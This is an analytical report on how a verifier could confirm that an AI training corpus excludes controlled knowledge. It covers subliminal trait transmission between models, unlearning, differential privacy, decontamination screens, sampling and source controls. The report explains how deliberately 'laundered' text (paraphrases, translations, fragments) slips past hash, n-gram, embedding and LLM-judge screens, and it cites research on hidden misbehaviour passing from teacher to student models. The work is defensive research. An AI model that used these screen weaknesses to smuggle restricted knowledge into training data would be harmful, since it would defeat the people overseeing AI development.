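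General reasoning is the more practical example. Anthropic says that, in its own research, distilling a leading model improved a student model's dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It explains that the student learns to reason better and can apply this to any subject. Anthropic gives no figures and has an interest in the conclusion, but the idea is plausible. Text that teaches only general reasoning would not break a ban on controlled knowledge, and a verifier who reviewed the exchanges by subject would find nothing to object to. Such text could still help the student connect facts already scattered through its corpus.

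*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its answers and trained a "student", a copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher with a general tendency to misbehave also passed that tendency on through numbers.

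In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether this also happens with ordinary prose. They wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, none of which mentioned animals. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased them under instructions to love a certain animal. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness and discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. Further filters removed words connected with the animal. For the main results, a third model checked a sample of the remaining paraphrases and rejected only about 2%.

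The researchers trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases by a teacher with no instructions about animals. They then asked both copies 50 questions about their favourite animals. Instructing the teacher to love dolphins raised the share of the student's answers naming dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and instructing it to love eagles raised the share naming eagles by 11.1. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins.

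These experiments concern traits such as preferences, not technical facts. None of them shows that a generator could pass on the error of Tolbury's clock through a sentence about microscopes. The student also already knows the animals it might come to favour, whereas a restricted method may be entirely new to it. Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, and they note that results are mixed when the two are different models. No human checked their paraphrases.

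Other researchers doubt that the effect is robust even for traits. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number-list experiments on open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at middling ranks and weak or absent at very low and very high ones. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

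Subliminal learning also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, a model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before any training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9% without them. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

It isn't clear whether this explains the result with paraphrases, because Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models. The main training run probably matters less to a verifier here, because developers normally train all the weights in it. Later fine-tuning on a generator's output deserves more attention, especially when the generator and the trained model share a base model. Reading the text would not reveal such a trait, so Gisler and colleagues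 suggest tracking where the text came from and testing the generator.

### Generators that lack the knowledge

The dependence on the generator can also help the verifier. If the generator contains no knowledge of K, a large corpus it writes from general knowledge will contain nothing about K unless someone puts K in a prompt.

A clean generator, unlike an ordinary one, has no restricted facts in memory to add when it rewrites a page. The rewrite contains no more information about K than the page did, so checking the page is enough. But the generator will copy any restricted fact already on the page. Rewriting removes what an earlier generator might have added only if the rewrite starts from a source without those additions.

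Removing the knowledge from an existing generator is difficult, because training a model to "unlearn" something often only hides it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate one that had never learned it. The first model came to behave like the second, but a small amount of further training brought the old ability back. When they instead trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of an unlearned one, it acquired the wanted behaviour but not the hidden ability.

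Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then training this damaged copy on the undamaged model's outputs. More noise made the removal more thorough but required more training. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

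This is encouraging for a verifier, because it suggests that a student mostly learns what is visible in its teacher's outputs. It seems to conflict with subliminal learning, where a student learned something that was not visible in those outputs. The starting weights may explain the difference. In the clearest cases of subliminal learning, the student began as a copy of the teacher's base model, whereas a student that starts from random weights has no such connection. An agreement that relied on clean generators could therefore require the trained model to start from different weights than the generator. This would be an easy precaution, though nobody has shown that it is sufficient.

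Proving that a generator is clean is harder. The verifier could demand a custody log for the generator's own training, but that log would have the same gap as the developer's. If another generator wrote part of that corpus, the verifier would need its log too. One way to end the chain is to use a generator trained only on text older than the controlled knowledge. The model that Luo and colleagues trained on text up to 1913 comes close, although modern traces are hard to remove completely from old books. Such a model could safely write about anything in its corpus, but it couldn't explain a modern scientific paper.

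Questioning the generator would give the verifier some evidence, but a model can store a fact and fail to produce it when asked in an unfamiliar way, as the experiments by Jang and colleagues with invented capitals showed. A stricter test would be to train a copy of the generator briefly on related material and see whether it gains the restricted ability much faster than a model known to lack it. This test requires access to the weights and a suitable comparison model, and it is less informative if the ability is easy to learn anyway.

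A clean generator may also be less capable. The best generators tend to have learned from the most text, and removing a restricted subject may weaken a model in neighbouring fields. A developer might accept that for ordinary web text but want a stronger generator for advanced chemistry, where the verifier has the most reason for concern.

### Limiting the influence of each document

If a verifier cannot establish what a generator knew, it might try to limit how much any single document could have taught it. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind, which researchers developed to protect people whose records are part of a dataset. Take two sets of training documents, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an additional document. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

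Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, adding or removing one document can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

To achieve this, a developer limits how far each document can move the weights in a training step and adds random noise to the total. Practical versions usually also allow a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee covers anything the model later writes, because generating text does not use the training documents again. A generator trained this way could therefore write a trillion tokens without weakening the protection for any one training document.

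The guarantee limits the effect of removing one document, but a banned fact may appear in many. If k documents state the same fact, removing each one can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all of them can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ε = 1 and k = 10, that factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The table gives the highest success rate that the guarantee permits for two facts when ε = 1. If none of the documents were in its corpus, a model would state the first fact correctly once in 1,000 attempts and guess the second, the museum's eight-digit code, once in 100 million.

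| Documents containing the fact | Largest possible factor | Fact guessed once in 1,000 attempts | Eight-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.0000027% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% | 0.00015% |
| 10 | 22,026 | No limit | 0.022% |
| 18 | 66 million | No limit | 66% |
| 19 | 178 million | No limit | No limit |

These are upper limits, and a real model might learn much less. But a verifier has to rely on the limit, because it is all that the mathematics guarantees. For most facts, a factor of 22,000 is too weak a limit to help. At ten documents, only something as hard to guess as the code still has meaningful protection, and at nineteen even that has none.

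Laundering can easily produce more copies than that, since a model usually needs many varied texts to learn a fact. To keep the total factor at 2.7 for a fact that appears in 1,000 documents, the developer would need ε = 0.001 per document. That much noise would also stop the model from learning most ordinary facts, since many of them appear in fewer than 1,000 documents.

A developer could instead apply the guarantee to groups, limiting the combined influence of all the documents that contain a given fact. The training software would then need a list of those documents, including the translations, the summaries and the guide to Tolbury that a model wrote from memory. If the verifier could produce that list, it could ask the developer to remove the documents instead.

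## Screening text before it enters the log

Screening is meant to find those documents by checking the content of a text before the developer admits it to the training corpus. The best measurements of how well screening works come from a related task called decontamination. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and a model that has trained on the questions scores better than it should. Developers therefore search their corpora for benchmark questions and delete what they find. A test question can reach a corpus as a paraphrase or a translation, just as a restricted report can.

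### Hashes and shared word sequences

The screen that takes the least computation rejects any document whose hash matches that of a restricted one. It almost never raises a false alarm, and it can ignore differences in spacing and capital letters, but it misses every reworded version.

Searches for shared word sequences tolerate small edits. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a common rule rejects any document that has a 13-gram in common with a test question. To compare whole documents, software can measure the overlap between A and B, the sets of n-grams in the two texts:

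J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of n-grams that both texts contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The sentence "The tower clock in Tolbury runs four minutes fast" has seven 3-grams. Changing "fast" to "slow" makes the sentence false, but six of the seven remain. The two sentences have eight different 3-grams between them, so J is 0.75. The travel article's version, "When the bell in Tolbury strikes noon, the real time is 11:56", is true but has no 3-gram in common with the original, so J is 0.

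MinHash makes this practical for billions of documents. Software hashes every n-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest value. Each distinct n-gram across two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the documents share that minimum only if both contain the n-gram, so their minimums match with probability J. Repeating this with 128 different hash functions reduces each document to 128 numbers, and the fraction that match between two documents is an estimate of J.

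*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of the entire training corpus for text that overlapped with any of 208 benchmarks. The developers removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026% of documents matched. Most of the removed matches were near-exact copies, so the low rate is not good evidence that rewritten questions were rare. The developers recorded the file and line of every match and logged every deletion, and a verifier could ask for the same records.

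The rate of false positives varies widely between datasets. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another report on open models, matching against benchmarks removed 17.41% of one multilingual dataset and 0.02% of another. Most of the removals from the first were false positives, which are common in multilingual data.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewritten test material the usual methods miss. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test question if the two have the same logical core, whatever their wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched about 260 gigabytes of the training data for Olmo 3, consisting of a 1% sample of the main training text and all the data from later stages. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers publish their corpus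 and had already tried to remove test questions from it.

Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of simple programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate in this data. In CodeForces, a set of harder tasks from programming competitions, 75.9% of the problems had one. The researchers then ran published decontamination methods on the pairs they had found.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
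|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (OpenAI's method for GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram match (OpenAI's method for GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| The Olmo team's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, partly because the Olmo team's filter had probably already removed the easiest cases and partly because the definition of a pair is broad. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs, the two texts posed different problems that the same algorithm solves, and only 9.9% were paraphrases in the same language. A search for word sequences can't reasonably be expected to connect two different problems, but laundered text can be just as far from its source in wording.

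### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software compares two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight Nvidia H100 processors to embed their 260 gigabytes. At four bytes per token, a corpus the size of Yandex's takes up about 70 terabytes. A leading developer could afford to run 1,000 H100s, which could embed it in less than five days.

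However, similarity is only a rough guide to shared content. In the Olmo data, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8.

*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) tested what happens when a developer deletes everything above a fixed similarity. Xin compared 1.67 million maths problems from sixteen public collections with 1,949 benchmark questions. Two reviewers labelled 594 of the resulting pairs without knowing how the software had classified them, and Xin used the labels to score eight removal rules, six of which are in the table. The two percentages come from collections Xin set aside for the final test, and the last column covers all the problems.

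| Removal rule | Real matches found | Flagged pairs that were real matches | Problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7% | 100% | 82 |
| Shared word sequences | 30% | 70% | 1,021 |
| Similarity of 0.95 or more | 63% | 82% | 1,491 |
| Similarity of 0.90 or more | 88% | 67% | 2,720 |
| Similarity of 0.80 or more | 99% | 16% | 16,067 |
| Judgement by a language model | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

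The rules in the three similarity rows also remove anything that shares enough word sequences. No similarity threshold found 90% of the real matches while keeping 90% of its flags correct. A closer check of 59 problems that the loosest rule would have removed found that 52 were different problems that only looked similar. Maths collections often reuse a problem with new numbers, and changing only a number has little effect on the embedding.

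This would be worse for a verifier, because the number may be the secret. A page with the museum's real shed code would probably have almost the same embedding as a page with a wrong code, although only the first contains controlled knowledge.

The shares of matches found are also somewhat overstated, because they are based only on matches among the pairs that Xin's word and embedding searches had already found. Nobody knows how many other matches there were.

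### Judgement by a language model

Xin's most reliable rule used a language model to check whether many of the doubtful pairs posed the same problem. Comparing every document with every question this way would take too much computation, so a less demanding search first selects the candidates.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, a version of Google's Gemini, against 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts posed the same task. When the test problem was only a part or a special case of the training text, the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly counted at most 5.5% of the other pairs as duplicates. The higher miss rates are probably more relevant to a verifier, since a controlled fact will often be a small part of a longer document.

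NVIDIA used a language model as a judge to clean the fine-tuning data for its Nemotron 3.5 models. For each benchmark question, software selected the 20 training texts with the best combined score for shared words and embedding similarity, plus the top two on each measure. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each pair of question and text that scored above a minimum. It labeled the text, for example as a copy, a paraphrase or a giveaway of the answer, and rated from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the text would give. NVIDIA removed texts that had a label that counts as contamination and a rating of at least 3.

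NVIDIA measured the system's accuracy on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, and GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. It altered every question in 13 ways and at four strengths, then counted how many altered versions the system still matched to the original.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench tasks recognised | GPQA Diamond questions recognised |
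|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Problem made more general | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words missing | 67.1% | 55.3% |

With strict settings, the judge on its own recognised 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks, embedding similarity 61.2% and shared word sequences 26.3%. The judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 questions from other benchmarks on similar subjects. The misses are less serious than they look, because the heaviest alterations often left too little of a question to identify it. In its real data, NVIDIA found maths problems translated into Chinese, some of which asked for a number derived from the original answer. These problems shared almost no word sequences with the benchmark.

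NVIDIA acknowledges that the judge cannot catch what the earlier searches miss, because it receives only the pairs they select. The system also compares only problem statements, so it misses texts that leak an answer in some other way. The altered questions only approximate how test material gets into a corpus.

### Where the comparison with test questions fails

All of these methods need something to compare a document with. A benchmark has a few hundred or a few thousand short questions, and developers can usually download them. A verifier may have some restricted reports and a description of the banned subject, but no list of every fact that someone could write about it, so a search for known items will miss any fact that isn't among them.

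Even a complete list might be unusable. If the developer runs the screen with an embedding model or a judge, the verifier would have to hand over the restricted text for comparison, and that text contains the knowledge that the agreement bans. A hash of a long report doesn't reveal the report, but it is the weakest screen. The verifier could instead run the screen on its own computers if the developer were willing to hand over the corpus.

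Spiesberger and colleagues think the contamination they found was probably accidental, whereas laundering is deliberate. Recognition rates measured on ordinary web text or on one company's altered questions therefore probably overstate how often screening would catch text that someone rewrote to hide its source. Misses are also more serious under a ban, because a developer who lets through one restricted fact in ten has broken it, while missing one test question in ten may raise a benchmark score slightly.

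### Topic classifiers

A topic classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples which texts belong to a subject, then scores how likely a new document is to belong to it. It doesn't need a list of facts. It depends less on wording than the other methods because a paraphrase, a summary or a page that a model wrote from memory will usually still be about the subject.

A classifier for public clocks would probably flag the Tolbury travel article and the digest of curiosities, along with every harmless page about clock repair. It would miss the ferry record, which is about a different subject.

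In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used this approach to keep models from learning biology relevant to weapons. They measured the result with public test questions on related but harmless knowledge. Their filter first searches for terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contain too few of these terms and pass without further review. The rest go to a small classifier, which selects the ones to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

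The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the keywords flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the final one. A looser filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5% there. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version of the test, in which they could not compare the possible answers. They showed no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology.

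This is a strong result for a filter that was never given a list of forbidden facts, but the filter also deletes harmless text. At a rate of 8.4%, it would remove 84 million documents from a corpus of a billion, and the researchers deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little. The keyword stage depends more on wording than the classifier does, and a verifier would need a list of terms for every language in the corpus.

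Filtering whole documents can remove too much or too little, because a long, harmless document may contain one restricted paragraph. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore tests filtering individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a restricted subject. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

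The researchers measured the effect by how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one in medicine. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the factor was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with placeholders. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

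The researchers' best token classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens, and the filter still worked well. But when they added random errors, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by removing more text. Larger models then learn most harmless subjects from what remains, but they lose some general ability.

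With token filtering, a document's hash would no longer be enough to establish what the model learned from it, so the custody log would also need to record which tokens the developer had hidden.

Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier recognises text about a subject, but a model may gain the restricted ability partly from text about something else. The fragments of a split document are one example.

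### How much missed text matters

Since every filter misses something, a filter's value depends on how much text a model needs to learn the controlled knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on the 24,453 documents about the restricted subject, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. The experiment stopped there, so it doesn't establish how much text would have restored the knowledge completely. Larger models might need less text.

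For an outsider, 305 million tokens is a lot of specialised text. Making the original dataset and similar ones, along with the test questions, cost more than $200,000. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.0017% of a corpus the size of Yandex's, so a developer could hide that much text there without noticeably changing the corpus.

Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their filtered models needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Among the largest models, those trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much as a model that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning. The factor was 3 when tokens were hidden only from the learning step, and 13 with placeholders. O'Brien and colleagues found a much stronger effect for document filtering. This may be because the two teams used different unlearning methods and different tests, since predicting medical text isn't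 the same as answering questions about it.

Narrower skills take much less text to learn. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. To imitate this rate with MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries, they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including four rewritten versions of each of 125 mysteries. They compared these models with models trained on clean data.

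After ten passes, the models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on the mysteries whose rewrites they had seen, and 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other mysteries from the same benchmark. On those other mysteries, the rewrites helped about as much as exact copies, or more. Part of Olmo 3's gain came from a drop in the score of the clean model it was compared with.

In other experiments by the same team, training on rewrites raised MBPP scores by 7 to 9 points, but it barely helped with logic-grid puzzles and sometimes lowered scores on them. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates did not substantially help on any of the three benchmarks, which suggests that the gains came from the content the rewrites shared with the benchmarks.

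Learning a single fact may take even less text, such as the 24 varied examples that O'Neill and colleagues used. A filter that misses 1% of the relevant text could therefore keep a model from learning a whole field but still let through a fact like the museum's code.

### Sampling a billion documents

A verifier who cannot have experts read the whole log could have them read a random sample. Let q be the share of laundered documents in the corpus and r the chance that a reviewer recognises one. A sample of n documents then turns up at least one with probability

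P = 1 − (1 − q · r)ⁿ

Suppose that 10,000 of a billion documents are laundered and that a reviewer recognises half of the laundered documents in the sample. Then q · r, the chance that a randomly sampled document is both laundered and recognised, is 5 in a million. A sample of 100,000 documents gives the verifier a 39% chance of finding at least one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 600,000 documents. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of laundered text.

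| Laundered documents in a billion | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | over 99.9% | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 39% | 600,000 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6 million |
| 24 | 0.1% | about a quarter of the corpus |

150,000 documents of a thousand tokens each would hold about as much text as the biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used. Sampling would almost certainly expose laundering on that scale but miss the 24 texts that might teach a single fact.

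The formula optimistically assumes that the reviewer has an independent 50% chance of recognising each document. If the developer laundered everything in the same way, the reviewer may recognise either nearly all of it or none, and the chance of success stays close to 50% however large the sample is. A verifier could estimate the recognition rate as NVIDIA did, by testing reviewers on altered versions of known harmless texts and recording results separately for each kind of alteration.

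China already has sampling rules for the training data of public generative AI services. TC260-003, a technical document that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, requires people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be acceptable. Software must check at least 10% of the data, and 98% of what it checks must pass. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has served this purpose since November 2025.

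If 10,000 documents in a corpus of a billion were laundered, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 4% chance of including one. The software check would cover 100 million documents, about 1,000 of them laundered. Because the rules would allow two million of the checked documents to fail, the corpus could pass even if the software recognised all 1,000. The rules are meant to limit common kinds of illegal or harmful content, for which a small sample is adequate. A ban on controlled knowledge would need a rule that treats a single confirmed document as a reason to investigate.

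Checking a sample can show that laundered text is present, but it removes very little of it. The sample of 600,000 documents would turn up only about three of the 10,000 laundered ones on average. To remove more, the developer has to screen the whole corpus. If software recognises half of the laundered documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will flag 5,000 documents correctly and about a million by mistake, so only about one flag in 200 will be right. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take one person almost 50 years of full-time work.

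A second, more careful judge could reduce this load. If it confirmed 90% of the correct flags and dismissed 99% of the false ones, experts would read about 14,500 documents, of which 4,500 would be laundered. It would probably do worse, because the harmless documents that the first screen flags are the ones that most resemble controlled knowledge.

No second judge would see the 5,000 laundered documents that the first screen missed. Those documents could teach a model about five facts if it needs a thousand texts to learn each one, or about 200 facts if it needs only 24.

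## Controlling sources and recording every transformation

Screening happens only after someone has had the chance to disguise a text. The parties can also apply controls earlier, while the restricted report is still recognisable. They could limit who may read the report, extend that restriction to anything written from it, require a record of every rewriting step, and let the verifier trace samples of text back to their origins.

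### Limiting who can read the source

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed proposal for limiting access to biological data. It would sort data about pathogens into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), according to how much each type could help a model gain dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would be at the lowest level and stay open.

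| Level | Condition for access | Some of the safeguards added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Audit logs, limits on download rates, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, monitoring across institutions |
| BDL-3 | Approval of the intended use | A secure research environment, risk scoring in real time |
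| BDL-4 | Pre-screening | Provenance records within that environment, facial recognition |

Controlling sources would help a verifier mainly by providing a register of who received the restricted material and when. This register would start at the source, earlier than a custody log, which starts at ingestion. The verifier could compare the register with the list of people who prepared training text and first check the documents of anyone who appears in both.

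The top two levels use trusted research environments, secure systems that hold the data while approved researchers send in code. Only results that pass a check may leave. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States already handle health records this way. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

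These environments prevent copying better than they prevent retelling, because a researcher can remember part of the data. The proposal would also allow vetted summaries out, so someone would have to judge whether each summary reveals the controlled fact.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on predictions about human viruses. Its predictions improved when researchers later trained it on some data of the kind that had been left out. Access limits therefore have to last as long as anyone can train the model further. The levels are also based on the assumption that a model's abilities stay close to what its data describes. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences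 alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise well from less sensitive data.

The burden of these controls falls largely on legitimate researchers. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. A secure environment for training AI would also need far more computing power than one for analysing health records, and they want it built with public money.

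*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent misuse of AI in biology. Their endorsement supports that aim, but not necessarily these five levels.

The proposal covers only newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. Even new data may have to be released quickly in an emergency. A post by a University of Virginia author, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), asks how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That seems sensible, but the data would stay public after the outbreak ended. Access limits are most useful for knowledge that few people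 have yet.

### Companies that sell training data

A laboratory may want to keep dangerous data to itself, but a data vendor's business is selling data. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes US companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which build specialised training data for AI developers. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but policymakers have ignored sales of data. Dagher argues that policymakers could stop these data sales under existing law.

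A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China also found that American firms help supply the data behind Chinese models. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk puts purchases by the six largest Chinese laboratories at roughly $500 million a year, though a newsletter is weak evidence for that figure.

Dagher is concerned with national advantage, and most of this data would not be controlled knowledge, but rules on sales would give a verifier records from a second party. *Myth Busters* (2025), a guide to the US Justice Department's Data Security Program, describes such a rule for sensitive personal data. A US company that sells this data to a foreign buyer must include a contract term forbidding resale to certain countries, and it must report any known or suspected violation.

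An agreement could require the same clause for restricted datasets. The clause would also have to cover summaries and translations, or a buyer could sell a rewritten version without violating it. The seller could report only the violations it learned about, and a buyer's customers have little reason to tell the seller.

A register of sales would miss some of what vendors provide. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), successful vendors work closely with their customers and also sell tools for managing and generating data. An expert who advises a developer over several months may pass on knowledge without delivering a dataset that contains it.

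### Making the restriction follow a rewritten text

Governments have long dealt with people who reword secrets. Executive Order 13526 defines derivative classification as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified, and marking the new document to match its source.

Section 2.1 of the order lets people do this without having original authority to classify information. An analyst who summarises a secret report must also put a name or personal identifier on the summary and, if it draws on several sources, include a list of them. Analysts must take training at least every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding excessive classification.

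Under a similar rule, the digest of Tolbury curiosities would be restricted because someone wrote it from the restricted report, even though the two share no sentences. The verifier could also use the list of sources to trace where the digest came from.

The rule relies on the writer to mark the digest, and someone who is laundering the report will leave the marking off. That omission is itself a violation, though, so a verifier who can connect the digest to the report doesn't have to prove that a model learned anything from it. The rule works less well for a generator that learned the report during training, because the people involved might not know that a new travel guide drew on the report.

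Honest writers tend to make the opposite mistake of marking too much, because they risk punishment mainly for marking too little and because copying a marking is easier than deciding which sentences need it. US agencies reported about 95 million derivative classification decisions in 2012, compared with about 73,000 original ones. Congress had already passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010.

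In a 2006 audit, the Information Security Oversight Office sampled records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives and found that 24% clearly should not have been removed and another 12% were doubtful. These were older records that agencies had reviewed again, so the error rate for new summaries may differ. A developer's staff would probably mark too much as well, adding to label creep and leaving a verifier with many marked documents that contain nothing controlled.

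### Restrictions that apply whatever the source

Derivative classification depends on a document's history, whereas the US Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" by subject matter. The category includes all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Because the definition does not mention sources, it covered the design that the Livermore physicists worked out from public literature.

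Export law is similar in some respects. An article in Just Security explains that US arms export rules define technical data by its function, and concludes that this definition can cover text written by an AI model. The responsible agencies had not issued authoritative guidance on how to apply the definition. The rules exempt information already in the public domain.

| Rule | What brings information under it | A paraphrase of a secret report | The same knowledge worked out from public sources |
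|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative classification | Use of classified information or a classification guide | Covered | Generally not covered for private people |
| Restricted Data | The subject | Covered | Covered in principle |
| Technical data in arms export law | What the information is needed for | Covered, unless already public | Covered, unless already public |

Like the rules on Restricted Data, a ban on controlled knowledge applies wherever the knowledge came from, so a verifier who finds a controlled fact in a log doesn't have to show its origin. Finding the fact is difficult, because someone has to read the text and recognise it. Records of what each text was derived from can only help the verifier decide where to look.

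A restriction this broad also affects people who have never seen a secret document. In 1979, the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author, Howard Morland, said it drew on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law can constitutionally apply to a private person's own conclusions.

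Public science poses the equivalent problem for AI training data. If the ban covers facts already in textbooks, developers must delete ordinary material from every corpus, but if it exempts published facts, one leak can end the protection. The parties would need to choose one of these rules before training starts, because a log cannot show which one the developer should have followed.

### Starting the log before the rewriting

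Whichever rule the parties choose, the verifier needs to know how each document was produced. The agreement could require the developer to log raw text first and to summarize, translate, paraphrase or split it only inside the recorded pipeline. Each output would get a lineage record listing its inputs, the tool and the operator.

Some of this is already standard advice. Scharrenberg and Sun (2025), in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU*, describe manifests that give the source, hash, time and licence status of each item. The cryptographic system from Akgül and colleagues links both the data and the preprocessing steps to the finished model. Its proofs took 17 to 31 seconds for each step of a light form of fine-tuning, so the method is still far from able to cover a main training run. It also cannot prove that a source description was true when the developer entered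 it.

The following invented record is for an article about pond life in Tolbury's park.

| Field | Entry | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Hash of the English article | Match it to the logged text |
| Parent | Hash of a German leaflet, with the web address and the time the crawler fetched it | Read the stored leaflet and compare the contents |
| Operation | Translation of the whole document | Check that nothing is missing or added |
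| Tool | Hash of the translation model's weights, with the software version | Run the same model |
| Instructions | Full prompt, settings and random seed | Look for content that did not come from the leaflet |
| Operator | Staff number 0417 | Interview the person and check the register of access to restricted material |
| Restrictions | None inherited | Compare with the leaflet's own record |

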